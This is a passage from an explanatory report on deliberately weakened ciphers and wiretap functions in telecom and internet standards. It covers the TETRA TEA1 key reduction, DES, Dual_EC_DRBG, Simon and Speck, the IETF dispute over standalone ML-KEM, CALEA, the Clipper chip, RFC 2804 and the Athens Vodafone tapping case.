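It is harder to say which government insisted on 32 bits. Murgatroyd said that some members of SAGE were "members of government" at the time and that the designers had help from "some government authorities", but he didn't name any governments. Roelofsen told the newspaper de Volkskrant that the Dutch government had imposed the weakness, and that a "tiny part" of that government had always known about it. TEA1 did have a Dutch connection, since Philips Crypto in Eindhoven designed it in 1996–97 as a consultancy job for SAGE, according to Crypto Museum's *TEA1*. But Roelofsen is one retired participant recalling events from decades earlier, and other governments may have made the same demand.

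Accounts also differ on who inside ETSI knew. According to Murgatroyd, who was not yet involved at the time, the project group writing the TETRA standard learned of the shortened key only when SAGE delivered the finished cipher. Cees Jansen, who helped develop TEA1 at Philips, told Crypto Museum that the short key was an ETSI requirement. Under ETSI's usual procedure, as 3GPP described it in 1999, the group that needed a cipher wrote the requirements, including whether it had to be exportable and whether to keep it secret. The project group may therefore have asked for an exportable cipher without knowing how much this would weaken it, and SAGE may have chosen the key length. Even so, the group knew about the short key once the cipher was delivered, so its earlier ignorance does not explain why the weakness stayed hidden for the next 25 years.

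### Was it a "backdoor"?

Midnight Blue calls the weakness a backdoor because TEA1 contains a step whose only purpose is to weaken the key. ETSI rejected the word in a statement on 24 July 2023, the day the news broke. It said it had specified TETRA's security "together with national security agencies" and that export rules determined the strength of the encryption.

Jansen also rejects the word. He told Crypto Museum that the designers had not hidden the shortening of the key in a complicated function or table, so any company that built TEA1 into a radio must have seen it. Jansen has a stake in how people describe his work, but he also has experience of deceptive work. In *Former Philips top cryptographer admits to compromising encryption devices*, he told the Dutch investigative programme Argos about an operation against Turkey during his time at Philips, and said "I did whatever my boss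 asked me."

His description of the design is accurate, but only people who had signed a confidentiality agreement could see it. In *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, Alich, Askeland and colleagues accept that the word is debatable, since the weakness is obvious to anyone with the specification. They also point out that an openly stated 32-bit key would have satisfied the export rules just as well. The longer key may have made radios simpler to build, because all four ciphers take keys of the same length and work with the same authentication system. That would explain why TEA1 accepts 80 bits, but not why nobody told buyers that it used only 32.

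Zetter told Murgatroyd that ETSI could have published the effective key length while keeping the design secret. He answered that customers were responsible for ensuring their systems were secure enough, but conceded that this was difficult with a private algorithm.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a backdoor. Anyone who learned of TEA1's short key could exploit it. That makes it a backdoor if the term covers any concealed weakness that helps those who know about it, but not if it means an entrance that only its owner can use. Both sides accept that the designers weakened the cipher on purpose and that its advertised key length was misleading.

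### How the secret held

ETSI gave the specifications only to "bona fide" manufacturers of TETRA equipment and a few other approved parties. Recipients had to sign a confidentiality agreement and protect their products against reverse engineering, and ETSI kept a register of who had a copy. An ETSI spokeswoman told Zetter that vendors knew about the shortened key and could have advised customers on how to compensate for it. Some may have done so privately, but Midnight Blue found that TEA1 had stayed in use for decades without "loud and clear warnings".

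Murgatroyd argued that buyers should have inferred from the existence of several ciphers that some were stronger than others. Zetter replied that a vendor would offer a power company only the products it was allowed to buy, so the company might never hear of the others. Murgatroyd agreed. 3GPP's public description of TEA1's security as "basic" was little help, because a buyer would have had to find it and guess that "basic" meant 32 bits.

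Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) noted that a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2006, about Italian plans to sell TETRA radios to Iran, described the encryption as "less than 40-bits". Someone in the US government evidently had a fair idea of TEA1's strength 17 years before the public did. Meijer and colleagues think hostile states probably had the specification as well, since confidentiality agreements do not prevent theft or spying. Independent researchers respected those agreements, so the secrecy kept out the people most likely to warn users.

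Keeping the algorithms secret seems to have discouraged research even on the parts of TETRA that anyone could read. Midnight Blue rated two flaws critical. One of them affects all the ciphers and could be found by reading the published standard, but nobody had reported it in more than 20 years. Murgatroyd used this in ETSI's defence, saying that apart from TEA1 the flaws had nothing to do with the secret algorithms. He was only partly right. According to Meijer and colleagues, two other flaws, in how TETRA hides radios' identities and sets up session keys, became apparent only once they had the algorithms.

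ETSI later said that secret ciphers were common practice in the early 1990s. But by 1999, 3GPP's security group was recommending that the new 3G ciphers be made public after expert evaluation, because GSM had shown how hard it was to keep widely distributed algorithms secret and because the group expected users to trust open ones more. ETSI still kept the TETRA ciphers secret. In October 2022 it announced replacements, which it said would secure TETRA networks for at least the next 20 years, and it kept those secret too.

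Murgatroyd said the second decision followed a "strong recommendation" from governments. Zetter's later articles attribute it to the British government, but in the published interview he speaks only of "governments". He said ETSI's board was told that national security required secrecy and accepted this, with no objections that he knew of. The recommendation was not an order, and ETSI could have refused it. When Zetter asked whether ETSI could publish the algorithms on its own authority, Murgatroyd answered, "I'd have to say yes." He said he didn't know why it hadn't.

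### What happened after ETSI published the ciphers

The interview helped change ETSI's position. Customers, security specialists and some of ETSI's own members criticised the plan to keep the new ciphers secret, and members who had opposed publication began to reconsider. In October 2023 about 30 member organisations, including operators, manufacturers, users and governments, agreed by full consensus to release everything, according to Zero Day's *European Standards Body Votes to Release Secret Algorithms*. ETSI announced the decision on 14 November, saying that public scrutiny allows people to find and deal with flaws "before widespread deployment occurs". The specifications came out in 2024, after almost three decades of deployment.

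Publication soon helped with a dispute about TEA3, the cipher for police outside Europe. Midnight Blue had noticed an oddity in one of the cipher's lookup tables, where two different inputs give the same output. A cryptographer told Zetter that this "absolutely reeks of a deliberate backdoor" and predicted a published attack within about a year. Murgatroyd had asked British government cryptographers, who told him the oddity was not a weakness. Zetter pointed out to him that they might have said so even if it was one.

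In 2024, Alich and colleagues publicly reported that they had found no practical way to exploit the table. But they did find that the part of TEA3 that handles the key, which should behave as a single 80-bit unit, splits into two 40-bit units. They wrote that this "hints at an intentional weakness at first glance", but they could not turn it into a practical attack either. They estimated that their most realistic attack, a general method that would also work on TEA2, would need equipment costing about €80 million. A journal version, *Observations on TETRA Encryption Algorithm TEA-3* (2025), reported the same split. The researchers still recommend replacing TEA3 with AES, the widely studied American encryption standard. Their work makes a hidden shortcut in TEA3 less likely, though one team's failure to find an attack does not rule one out.

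TEA5, TEA6 and TEA7 are all built on Rijndael, the cipher behind AES, and take 192-bit keys. But ETSI again deliberately weakened one of its ciphers. TEA7, which it introduced in 2022 to succeed TEA1 and TEA4, reduces the key to an effective 56 bits. Trying every key at a billion keys a second would take a little over two years, and a thousand machines at that speed could finish in less than a day. This time buyers can find out about the reduction because the specification is public, but the export rules that ETSI gives as its reason for weakening ciphers remain in place.

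It also did not repair radios already in use. ETSI cannot lengthen TEA1's key without making old and new equipment incompatible. It was still maintaining the cipher in July 2025, when it reissued its *Rules for the management of the TETRA standard encryption algorithms* (2025). Midnight Blue advises users to treat TEA1 traffic as unencrypted. It has no hard evidence that anyone has exploited the weakness, though passive eavesdropping would leave no trace.

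### The extra layer

In 2023, ETSI advised TEA1 users to add end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message in the sender's radio and unscrambles it only in the recipient's, so the network between them cannot read it. Murgatroyd said the British emergency services already used it on top of TEA2. But the ciphers ETSI decided to publish were those for the radio link, and manufacturers' end-to-end products remained proprietary.

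Midnight Blue therefore bought and reverse-engineered one, a popular product from the radio maker Sepura. Such products are aimed at users like intelligence agencies and special forces, according to heise online's *Digital public authority radio*, and confidentiality agreements had again prevented public scrutiny. In August 2025 the researchers reported that one of the product's encryption options deliberately reduces a 128-bit AES key to 56 bits. That makes a search for the key 2<sup>72</sup> times shorter, a bigger loss than in TEA1, although the remaining key is longer. They also found that an attacker without any key could insert false speech into an encrypted call, and that the fix for one of the critical 2023 flaws was insufficient, according to The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025).

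The 56-bit finding concerns one option in one product and does not show that other end-to-end systems are weak. But Schneier on Security's *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* reports that ETSI had endorsed the design the product implements, and that it is unclear who uses the weakened option or whether they know it is weakened. Midnight Blue advises users to check which version they have, according to Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities*.

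## What happened when intelligence agencies took part in open cryptography standards?

Small groups designed the GSM and TETRA ciphers in secret, but the US National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects the American government's own communications, has taken part in standards that anyone could read and comment on. At least one of these open standards very probably contained a deliberate weakness, so openness alone may not keep a standard secure.

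### DES: a shorter key and stronger tables

In 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for a cipher to protect unclassified government data. IBM offered the only serious candidate. The bureau had little cryptographic expertise, so it asked the NSA to evaluate the design. The bureau published the cipher for comment in 1975 and adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks and other companies then used around the world.

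According to a declassified internal NSA history, the NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the DES key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. A 56-bit key has 256 times fewer possible values than a 64-bit one. The GSM engineers recalled that Britain also asked for 48 bits a decade later.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University objected publicly that a 56-bit key was too short. In 1977 they estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. An intelligence agency could have afforded one, but hardly anyone else could. The bureau held workshops on the criticism and kept the key length. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built such a machine for less than $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours.

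Critics also distrusted the cipher's "S-boxes", lookup tables at the core of the design, because the government kept the reasons for their contents secret. The suspicion turned out to be wrong. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful method of attack called differential cryptanalysis, which defeated several other ciphers, but DES resisted it unusually well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained that IBM had known about the method since 1974 and had built the tables to withstand it. IBM kept quiet after talking to the NSA, which did not want to help other countries improve their ciphers. Coppersmith credits IBM with the design, while the NSA history gives the agency some of the credit for strengthening the tables.

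The two changes were consistent because they affected different attackers. The better tables closed a shortcut that a clever attacker with little money might have found, while the shorter key left DES open to an attacker who could afford a very large machine. Public reviewers could see that the key was short, but they couldn't settle the argument about the tables for 17 years because the people who knew why the tables had changed wouldn't say.

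### Dual_EC_DRBG: a warning that went unheeded

Computers make secret keys from random numbers, so someone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four random-number generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which came from the NSA. ISO and the American national standards organisation, ANSI, also adopted Dual_EC_DRBG. The generator relies on two fixed constants, and whoever chose them could have kept a secret number that links them and can be used to predict the generator's future output.

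In 2004, a NIST cryptographer working on the standard asked where the second constant had come from, according to emails NIST later released. A colleague on the project replied that they could have generated it more openly, but "NSA kyboshed this idea", and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. The standard included a method for users to generate their own constants, but a product had to use the published ones to qualify for government certification.

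In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, explained the problem at a cryptography conference. They did not accuse the NSA of keeping the secret number, and nobody could prove whether it had. The generator was far slower than the alternatives, and others had already shown that its output was slightly biased. Many specialists assumed that nobody would choose it, and NIST left it in the standard.

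The security company RSA had made the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG the default in a widely used software toolkit. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to do so. RSA denied knowingly adopting a flawed generator.

In September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica used NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden to describe an NSA programme to influence commercial encryption, and the Times linked it to the 2006 standard. The NSA had requested money in its budget documents to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems", according to a Reuters report quoted in Schneier on Security's *ISO Rejects NSA Encryption Algorithms* (2017). NIST advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG within days and withdrew it in April 2014, more than six years after the conference talk.

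The evidence that Dual_EC_DRBG was compromised is strong, although nobody outside the NSA has seen the secret number, if it exists. The NSA supplied the constants, opposed a more open way of choosing one of them and had a budget for this kind of work. Others also targeted the weakness. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed that someone had planted unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers found that the intruder had replaced a constant in Juniper's version of the generator.

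### AES: rivals with a reason to look for flaws

NIST had run a much better process a few years before it adopted Dual_EC_DRBG. In 1997 it invited cryptographers worldwide to propose ciphers for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which would replace DES. Each cipher had to support keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, and each team had to publish its design and explain its choices. Fifteen candidates qualified in 1998. Over the next two years the teams and other researchers tried to break the ciphers and compared results at public conferences.

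MAGENTA, a cipher from Deutsche Telekom, failed early. Cryptographers in the audience found weaknesses in it as soon as the company presented it at the first conference. GEA-1, which SAGE designed in secret and finished the same year, did not undergo this kind of public scrutiny.

In October 2000, NIST chose Rijndael, a cipher by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) and published a detailed explanation of its choice. The NSA had advised on the finalists but had not entered a cipher of its own. In 2003 the US government approved AES for classified information, so its own secrets came to depend on the cipher. The best published attack on full AES with a 128-bit key is about four times faster than trying every key, which makes no practical difference.

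NIST standardized both AES and Dual_EC_DRBG within six years and opened both drafts to public comment. But in the AES contest, teams could improve their own chances by breaking a rival's cipher, so some of the world's best cryptographers spent years looking for flaws. Dual_EC_DRBG was one of four generators in a long technical document. It did not have to beat the other three to be included, and hardly anyone stood to gain from studying it.

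### Simon and Speck: ISO refuses

In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for small, cheap devices such as sensors. The United States proposed them to ISO's cryptography group in 2014. In a paper for that group, the NSA explained that an international standard would make it easier for the Defense Department to buy secure commercial equipment. It also attested that it knew of no technique that would let the NSA "or any other entity" exploit either family.

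After Dual_EC_DRBG, that assurance did little to convince the experts. Reuters reported that more than a dozen of those involved feared the NSA might be promoting ciphers it could break. They objected partly because of the agency's past and partly because of how it behaved during the discussions. Tomer Ashur, who represented Belgium, said the NSA had refused to justify certain design choices in Simon and had attacked some of the experts as incompetent. People had asked him why the same experts seemed content with Russian and Chinese ciphers, and in comments published by Tech Monitor, a technology news site, he gave the NSA's behaviour as one reason.

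The original publication had contained no security analysis, and the NSA did not release design notes until 2017. The NSA also offered to drop the versions with the shortest keys and blocks, but ISO still rejected both ciphers in April 2018, after three and a half years. Its procedure required agreement among the experts and then among the national bodies. ISO later told Tech Monitor that the proposal was probably dead but that the procedure left some room to revive it.

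The experts may have rejected good ciphers. Researchers had studied Simon and Speck closely by then and had not broken the full version of either. In *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO* (2018), Bruce Schneier, a security specialist and longstanding critic of NSA surveillance, wrote that he doubted they contained backdoors. But the objectors could block the proposal without proving a flaw, because the NSA had not given them enough reason to trust it. The critics of Dual_EC_DRBG, by contrast, had no vote, and NIST acted only after a leak.

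Despite the refusal, another ISO committee, which writes standards for radio-frequency identification tags, published specifications for both ciphers later in 2018, so a sponsor that loses in one committee may still succeed in another.

### What NIST changed after its outside review

In 2014 NIST asked seven outside experts, including the cryptographers Ron Rivest and Bart Preneel, to examine how it had come to adopt Dual_EC_DRBG. In its own account, included in the experts' report, NIST acknowledged that people had raised the problem several times during drafting, but that the team had trusted the NSA's expertise, relied on a small circle that was slow to accept outside criticism, and kept poor records. The experts advised NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it where necessary.

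In 2016, NIST published a new description of its process, in which it committed to being open, documenting its decisions and regularly reviewing old standards. A recent example is its review of its guidance on TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. NIST (2026) asked for public comments in May 2026, published them, and in November announced that it would revise the guidance and listed the planned changes.

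These changes make it harder for NIST to overlook a warning like the one in 2007, but US law still requires NIST to consult the NSA. The changes also have not satisfied everyone. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein sued NIST in 2022 for records of its dealings with the NSA over post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

### Should post-quantum encryption have a second lock?

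Bernstein is also the most persistent opponent in a dispute at the IETF, which has long refused to write wiretapping functions into its protocols. When a browser connects to a website over TLS, the two computers first agree on a secret key. A large quantum computer could break the conventional mathematics behind this, so someone who records the connection today could decrypt it once such a machine exists. In August 2024 NIST therefore standardised a replacement, ML-KEM, which it had selected through another open competition.

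The IETF has specified a "hybrid" exchange that combines ML-KEM with a conventional algorithm, so an attacker has to break both. The IESG (2026), which approves IETF documents, cleared the hybrid for the standards track in February 2026, and it has since come out as RFC 10024, with one combination marked as recommended. About 70% of browser traffic to the internet company Cloudflare already used hybrid ML-KEM by December 2026, according to Kernel-Error's *Post-Quantum-TLS wird ernst* (2026), a German technical blog post. The dispute is about whether the IETF should also publish a version that uses ML-KEM alone.

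Opponents argue that this removes a backup that adds little data or computing time. Lee (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, estimated that the conventional algorithm adds 32 bytes and less than a millisecond of computing time. ML-KEM's public key alone takes 1,184 bytes in the most common version. New cryptography sometimes fails suddenly. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE, a candidate that had reached the fourth round of NIST's competition, in about an hour on a single processor core. If something similar happened to ML-KEM, every recorded connection that had relied on it alone could become readable, and no software update could undo that.

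Supporters answer that ML-KEM has already survived years of public attempts to break it, that one algorithm is simpler to build and check than two, and that some buyers have to use it alone. *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026), a February 2026 draft, gave regulations that require standalone use as one of its motives. Other standards bodies also want a text they can cite, including 3GPP, which asked for stable references for its post-quantum work. Dukhovni (2026), replying to Lee, pointed out that publication would only tell people who had already chosen standalone ML-KEM how to use it.

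Both sides accept that TLS stays secure with ML-KEM alone if ML-KEM is sound, and that a hybrid stays secure if either of its parts is. The Connolly draft of September 2026 cites formal analyses that show this. The two sides disagree about how likely ML-KEM is to fail, and about whether publication amounts to an endorsement. The standalone version will be an "Informational" document marked N, which means the IETF has made no statement about its suitability. Tanja Lange, another cryptographer who opposes it, expects readers to treat it as an IETF endorsement anyway.

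#### The accusation against the NSA

In an April 2026 complaint, Bernstein wrote that the NSA "is trying to buy IETF endorsement of weakened cryptography" (cr.yp.to, 2026). The NSA does have purchasing power. Its rules for US national security systems require ML-KEM but not a conventional algorithm alongside it. Kernel-Error reported that in December 2026 the agency urged the operators of those systems to insist on its approved algorithms in new purchases. Manufacturers that want those contracts have a reason to support a standard for ML-KEM alone, much as makers of GSM equipment had a reason to accept exportable ciphers.

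But that shows only that the NSA wants the option. Nobody has produced evidence that the agency knows of a flaw in ML-KEM. The algorithm's designers, most of them European, published their reasoning, and ML-KEM has no unexplained constants like those in Dual_EC_DRBG. The NSA is also telling the operators of America's most sensitive systems to rely on ML-KEM, which would be reckless if it knew of a flaw and expected other states to find it. Bernstein also has his own interests, since he designed the conventional algorithm in the most popular hybrid and helped design competitors to ML-KEM. These points don't rebut his argument that the second algorithm adds very little overhead.

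#### How the IETF reached "rough consensus"

The working group's chairs announced in April 2025 that there was consensus to adopt the draft, and Bernstein appealed. He complained on cr.yp.to (2025) that one of the two officials responsible never replied and the other gave excuses, including that Bernstein had sent his complaint as a PDF. In its response to that appeal, *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), the IESG found no fault in how the officials had handled the complaint and declined to rule directly on whether consensus existed. After a second appeal, the IESG (2025) accepted that whether consensus existed was still an open question and had an official re-examine it. That official agreed with the chairs.

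Adoption only meant that the group would work on the text. Whether to publish it took three more rounds of comment:

| Round | Result |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | The chairs found no consensus to publish |
| February 2026 | 22 people objected, by Bernstein's count |
| June–July 2026 | The chairs declared rough consensus to publish |

Bernstein's list of 22 people who objected in February includes Preuß Mattsson of Ericsson and Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads the European Commission's team on post-quantum cryptography. Some critics changed their minds after the text was revised, including one who withdrew his technical objections. Another had raised a problem with random-number generators, and the July draft included a warning about it that cited research on Dual_EC_DRBG.

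After the third round, the chairs reported support of "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with proven expertise. Da Pieve asked how they had reached that figure. Joseph Salowey, one of the chairs, replied that the emails were public and that the chairs would not release any further analysis. In *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, Ivezic (2026) calls the decision to publish defensible but criticises this refusal. Ivezic, who runs a consultancy on quantum security, argues that chairs who report a figure should be able to show how they got it.

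The chairs have a reason not to count every email equally, because a simple count would reward whichever side recruited more people. Lee had appealed to people outside the group to join in, and had complained that an NSA employee was supporting the draft. A reply in the same discussion defended the employee as a regular at IETF meetings and noted that the chairs were free to ignore dozens of newcomers who arrived only to object. But if the chairs don't explain how they choose whose views count, outsiders cannot check whether they answered the objections or just sided with the larger group.

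The Internet Architecture Board, the IETF's final appeal body for such technical disputes, rejected Bernstein's latest challenge on 30 June. In a clarification quoted in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, the board said it had not found that the chairs exceeded their discretion, which is narrower than agreeing with their judgement. The IESG then invited comments from the whole IETF until 13 August in its *Last Call* (2026). By 12 October the draft had reached the RFC Editor's queue, the last stage before publication, according to the Connolly document's status page.

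The case is unproven by the test for a compromised standard. The NSA has an interest in the standalone version, but the hybrid remains the recommended choice. Protection will fall only where buyers or manufacturers choose to leave out the second algorithm, so the purchasing rules are at least as important as the IETF's text.

### Which safeguards worked?

| Case | Were the design choices explained? | Did outsiders test it before adoption? | Could sceptics block it? |
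|---|---|---|---|
| DES | No | Yes, but without the reasons for the tables | No |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | No, not the constants | A little | No |
| AES | Yes | Yes, for about two years | NIST could reject any candidate |
| Simon and Speck | Only in part, and late | Yes | Yes |
| Standalone ML-KEM | Yes | Yes, for years | Only if the chairs judged that consensus was lacking |

Public comment by itself did not protect users, because comment periods don't oblige anyone to act on objections. Critics of DES were right about the key length and critics of Dual_EC_DRBG were right about the constants, but in both cases the institution in charge trusted the NSA and went ahead with the standard.

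Publishing the reasons for design choices helps most when the choices look arbitrary, as tables and constants often do. Without those reasons, analysts can miss a real weakness or spend years suspecting a sound design, as they did with DES. Having to justify every constant also deters designers from planting a weakness, because it leaves fewer places to hide one. The NSA seems to have understood this when it opposed a more open choice of constants for Dual_EC_DRBG.

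Independent analysis worked best when somebody had a strong reason to do it. The AES contest gave analysts that reason, and NIST repeated the method for post-quantum algorithms. A competition tests the algorithm but not every later decision about how to use it. ML-KEM came through NIST's contest, but the IETF had to decide separately, by judging consensus, whether to use it without a backup algorithm.

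Participants stopped a proposal that an intelligence agency wanted only when they had real power to refuse it. ISO's national experts could reject Simon and Speck without first proving them weak. That power can also keep out sound designs, and a large enough group of national bodies might use it for political or commercial reasons. Rejecting a sound cipher usually does little harm, since there are others to choose from. Rejecting a sound standard would do more harm if it had no substitute and was needed to implement a law by a fixed date.

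## What did wiretapping requirements add to networks, and who else used them?

A government can listen to phone calls without a weak cipher if it can get readable copies from the operator. Since the 1990s, the United States and European countries have required operators to be able to copy a chosen customer's communications and deliver them to the authorities. In Greece, intruders used this function to tap the prime minister's phone. In the United States, Chinese hackers copied information that courts had ordered phone companies to give to the police.

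### How a legal duty becomes a network function

Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) in 1994, when new technology was making phone lines harder to tap. *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), from the US telecom regulator, the FCC, summarises the law's requirements. Carriers must be able to intercept a subscriber's communications, supply data such as the numbers dialled, and deliver both to the government. They must do so unobtrusively and protect the privacy of communications they are not authorised to intercept. In 2005 the FCC extended these duties to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect to the ordinary phone network.

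Under CALEA, a carrier complies if it follows a publicly available standard from an industry association or standards body, much as following a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity in the EU. The law does not let any agency dictate the design of equipment, but if the government considers a standard deficient, it can ask the FCC to set requirements. The FBI and the Justice Department did this in 1998, and the FCC added several functions that the industry's committee had left out.

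In January 1995, the Council of the EU adopted a list of police requirements for interception. The list drew on work by an international group of police and security agencies that the FBI had brought together. It did not bind operators, but national laws did. ETSI wrote standards for the connection between an operator and an agency, and a subgroup of 3GPP's security group, SA3-LI, now specifies interception for mobile networks. ETSI describes its own work and 3GPP's as "confined to technical matters".

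In outline, the function works like this:

| Step | Who or what carries it out | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | A court or another legal authority | The order names a target |
| Activation | The operator's staff, through an administration system | The system records who started the tap |
| Copying | The operator's exchange | It copies only the target's communications |
| Delivery | A link from the operator to the agency | The link is restricted and protected |

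Accounts differ on how much influence the police have over these standards. In 2019 the EU's Counter-Terrorism Coordinator complained that industry interests drove 3GPP and that companies' votes far outweighed those of law enforcement, according to internal papers described in Statewatch's *A world without wiretapping?*. Europol, the EU's police agency, added that only a few people represented interception there, some as a secondary task. But Becker, ten Oever and Nanni, in *The standardisation of lawful interception technologies in the 3GPP*, concluded from the subgroup's mailing list that European and North American governments and their consultants write the interception standards, which manufacturers and operators then implement worldwide.

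Both accounts can be right. Governments have strong influence in SA3-LI, and 3GPP's rules protect options that national regulations require. Governments have less influence in the other groups, whose decisions about encryption and identifiers determine how much there is to intercept. European police objected to several of those decisions when 3GPP designed 5G.

### The Clipper chip: a standard that buyers refused

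CALEA required a carrier to decrypt a customer's call only if the carrier had supplied the encryption and held the means to undo it. The White House had a separate plan for encrypted calls that carriers could not decrypt. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt phone conversations. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves and decrypt the target's calls.

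The Clipper chip's cipher had an 80-bit key, when the government rarely let companies export ciphers with keys much longer than 40 bits. The chip was meant to offer strong protection against everyone except the government. It became a federal standard in February 1994, although almost all the public comments opposed it. Later that year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the chip's encryption while defeating the police access that was its main purpose.

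Clipper was voluntary, and hardly anyone outside the government wanted it. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone whose keys the US government held, and Americans could use other encryption. The government had abandoned the chip by 1996. CALEA succeeded in the same years because it was compulsory and applied to the network, so customers could not avoid wiretap functions by switching phone companies.

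### Why the IETF declined to write wiretap standards

In 1999, participants in an IETF working group on internet telephony asked whether its protocol should support interception. This would have been a first for the IETF, so in October its leaders put the question to everyone in a message titled *The IETF's position on technology to support legal intercept*. They asked whether, if such functions had to exist, it would be better for the IETF to make them as secure as possible and ensure that they kept a reliable audit record.

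Nearly 500 people joined the mailing list for the debate, and 29 spoke at a meeting in Washington. In a show of hands there, few supported adding wiretapping functions and many opposed it, but a sizeable share abstained. ICIR's *Papers on the history of interactions*, a timeline of the IETF's dealings with governments, quotes a Wired report that the decision took "four months, a grim debate, and thousands of mailing list messages".

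In RFC 2804, published in May 2000, the IETF said it would not consider wiretapping requirements when writing its standards. It took no moral position because its participants did not agree on one. Its practical objection was that interception laws vary between countries, while its protocols have to work in all of them.

RFC 2804 also makes a security argument that applies no matter who is listening. To support wiretaps, a system must be able to pass on people's words without their knowledge, so it can guarantee privacy only while nobody uses that function. The function also makes the system more complex, which makes accidental flaws more likely. The IETF therefore concluded that a wiretap function lowers security "even when it is not being exercised".

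The refusal did not keep interception off the internet, and the IETF had not expected it to. RFC 2804 noted that ordinary network features already made many taps possible, and it encouraged companies to publish their interception designs so that others could look for flaws. In October 2004 the equipment maker Cisco published one in the IETF's document series, with a note that such designs were vendor-specific and not a matter for IETF standards. Fred Baker, who had chaired the IETF when it issued RFC 2804, was one of the document's three authors, and he later pointed network engineers to the design in the mailing-list thread *New Rules On Internet Wiretapping Challenged* (2005).

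### The argument over access

Police defend wiretapping requirements by pointing out that each wiretap order concerns a particular target, and that a judge or other authority decides whether the reasons for it are good enough. CALEA was meant to preserve the existing power to wiretap as technology changed. Police argue that without the law, criminals could escape a lawful order by using a newer kind of phone. They also argue that elected legislatures, rather than engineers, should decide how to balance privacy against public safety.

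A common interface also makes access easier to control. CALEA requires the "affirmative intervention of an individual officer or employee of the carrier" before an interception inside the carrier's exchanges can begin, so police cannot start a tap alone. The operator can check the order and keep a record. Many experts can review a standard design, whereas each operator might otherwise improvise its own. A wiretap function can also be limited to named targets and logged. This is an advantage over the weakened ciphers in GSM and TETRA, which anyone with a suitable receiver can exploit without leaving a trace.

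Security researchers reply that these limits constrain only people who use the function as intended, and that an intruder who reaches it can use it to copy communications secretly. Europol, the EU's police agency, acknowledged part of this risk in a 2019 paper on 5G. It warned that criminals might access or alter the lists of phone numbers under surveillance, because operators were moving functions from equipment in locked rooms into software. Europol knew of no commercial hardware that could prevent such attacks.

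The dispute is sharper over exceptional access, which means giving agencies a way into encrypted communications that only the participants could otherwise read. In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), fifteen specialists, including Blaze and Ross Anderson, argued that it would force companies to give up good practices such as forward secrecy, complicate systems, and concentrate valuable keys where attackers would look for them. They also asked which countries' agencies would get access to a product sold worldwide.

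In 2018, two officials from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, proposed a way to wiretap encrypted conversations without weakening the cipher or storing master keys. A messaging company could silently add an agency to a conversation as an extra participant. They compared this to the clips that police once attached to phone lines. RFC 2804 had used almost the same example 18 years earlier, warning that an encrypted conference call that allowed wiretapping would have to stop participants from knowing who else received the keys. Under the GCHQ proposal, users could no longer trust the list of people in the conversation.

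Supporters of access can fairly answer that no system is perfectly secure and that companies already guard very dangerous secrets, such as the keys that approve software updates. The amount of risk an access function adds is therefore partly an empirical question, and two large break-ins provide some evidence.

### Athens, 2004–2005

Unknown people tapped mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network from about August 2004, the month of the Athens Olympics, until March 2005. The targets included the prime minister, the mayor of Athens and at least 100 other prominent people, one of them a US embassy employee, according to an article quoted in Schneier's *Story of the Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (2007).

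*The Athens Affair*, an article by the computer scientists Prevelakis and Spinellis, is the main technical account of the case. It describes how investigators found rogue software in the exchanges, installed either from outside or with an insider's help. The central point, as Spinellis later summarised it, was that the software exploited the exchanges' lawful interception capability.

Vodafone's supplier, Ericsson, had added the copying function to the exchanges in a 2003 software upgrade, but Vodafone did not have the administration system that operators normally use to start and record taps. The intruders used the copying function directly. The safeguards in the table above depended largely on the missing administration system.

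Vodafone's response made the investigation harder. Prevelakis and Spinellis criticise the company for mishandling important log files and for removing the rogue software at once, which alerted the culprits. Vodafone was fined €76 million in December 2006. The Register (2007) reported in July that police had arrested nobody and that speculation centred on foreign intelligence agencies, especially the NSA. Greek authorities issued a warrant for a former US embassy official in 2015, but no court has established who was responsible.

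Steven Bellovin, who had been on the IETF board that endorsed RFC 2804, concluded in *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007) that good logs and procedures matter and that built-in wiretap facilities are themselves a danger. A defender of interception standards could accept the first point and dispute the second, since a complete, well-run installation would have been harder to abuse. The police wiretap function saved the intruders much of the work of writing their own copying code, though people skilled enough to reprogram an exchange might have written it themselves anyway. The function was there only because governments require operators to be able to tap calls.

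### Salt Typhoon, from 2024

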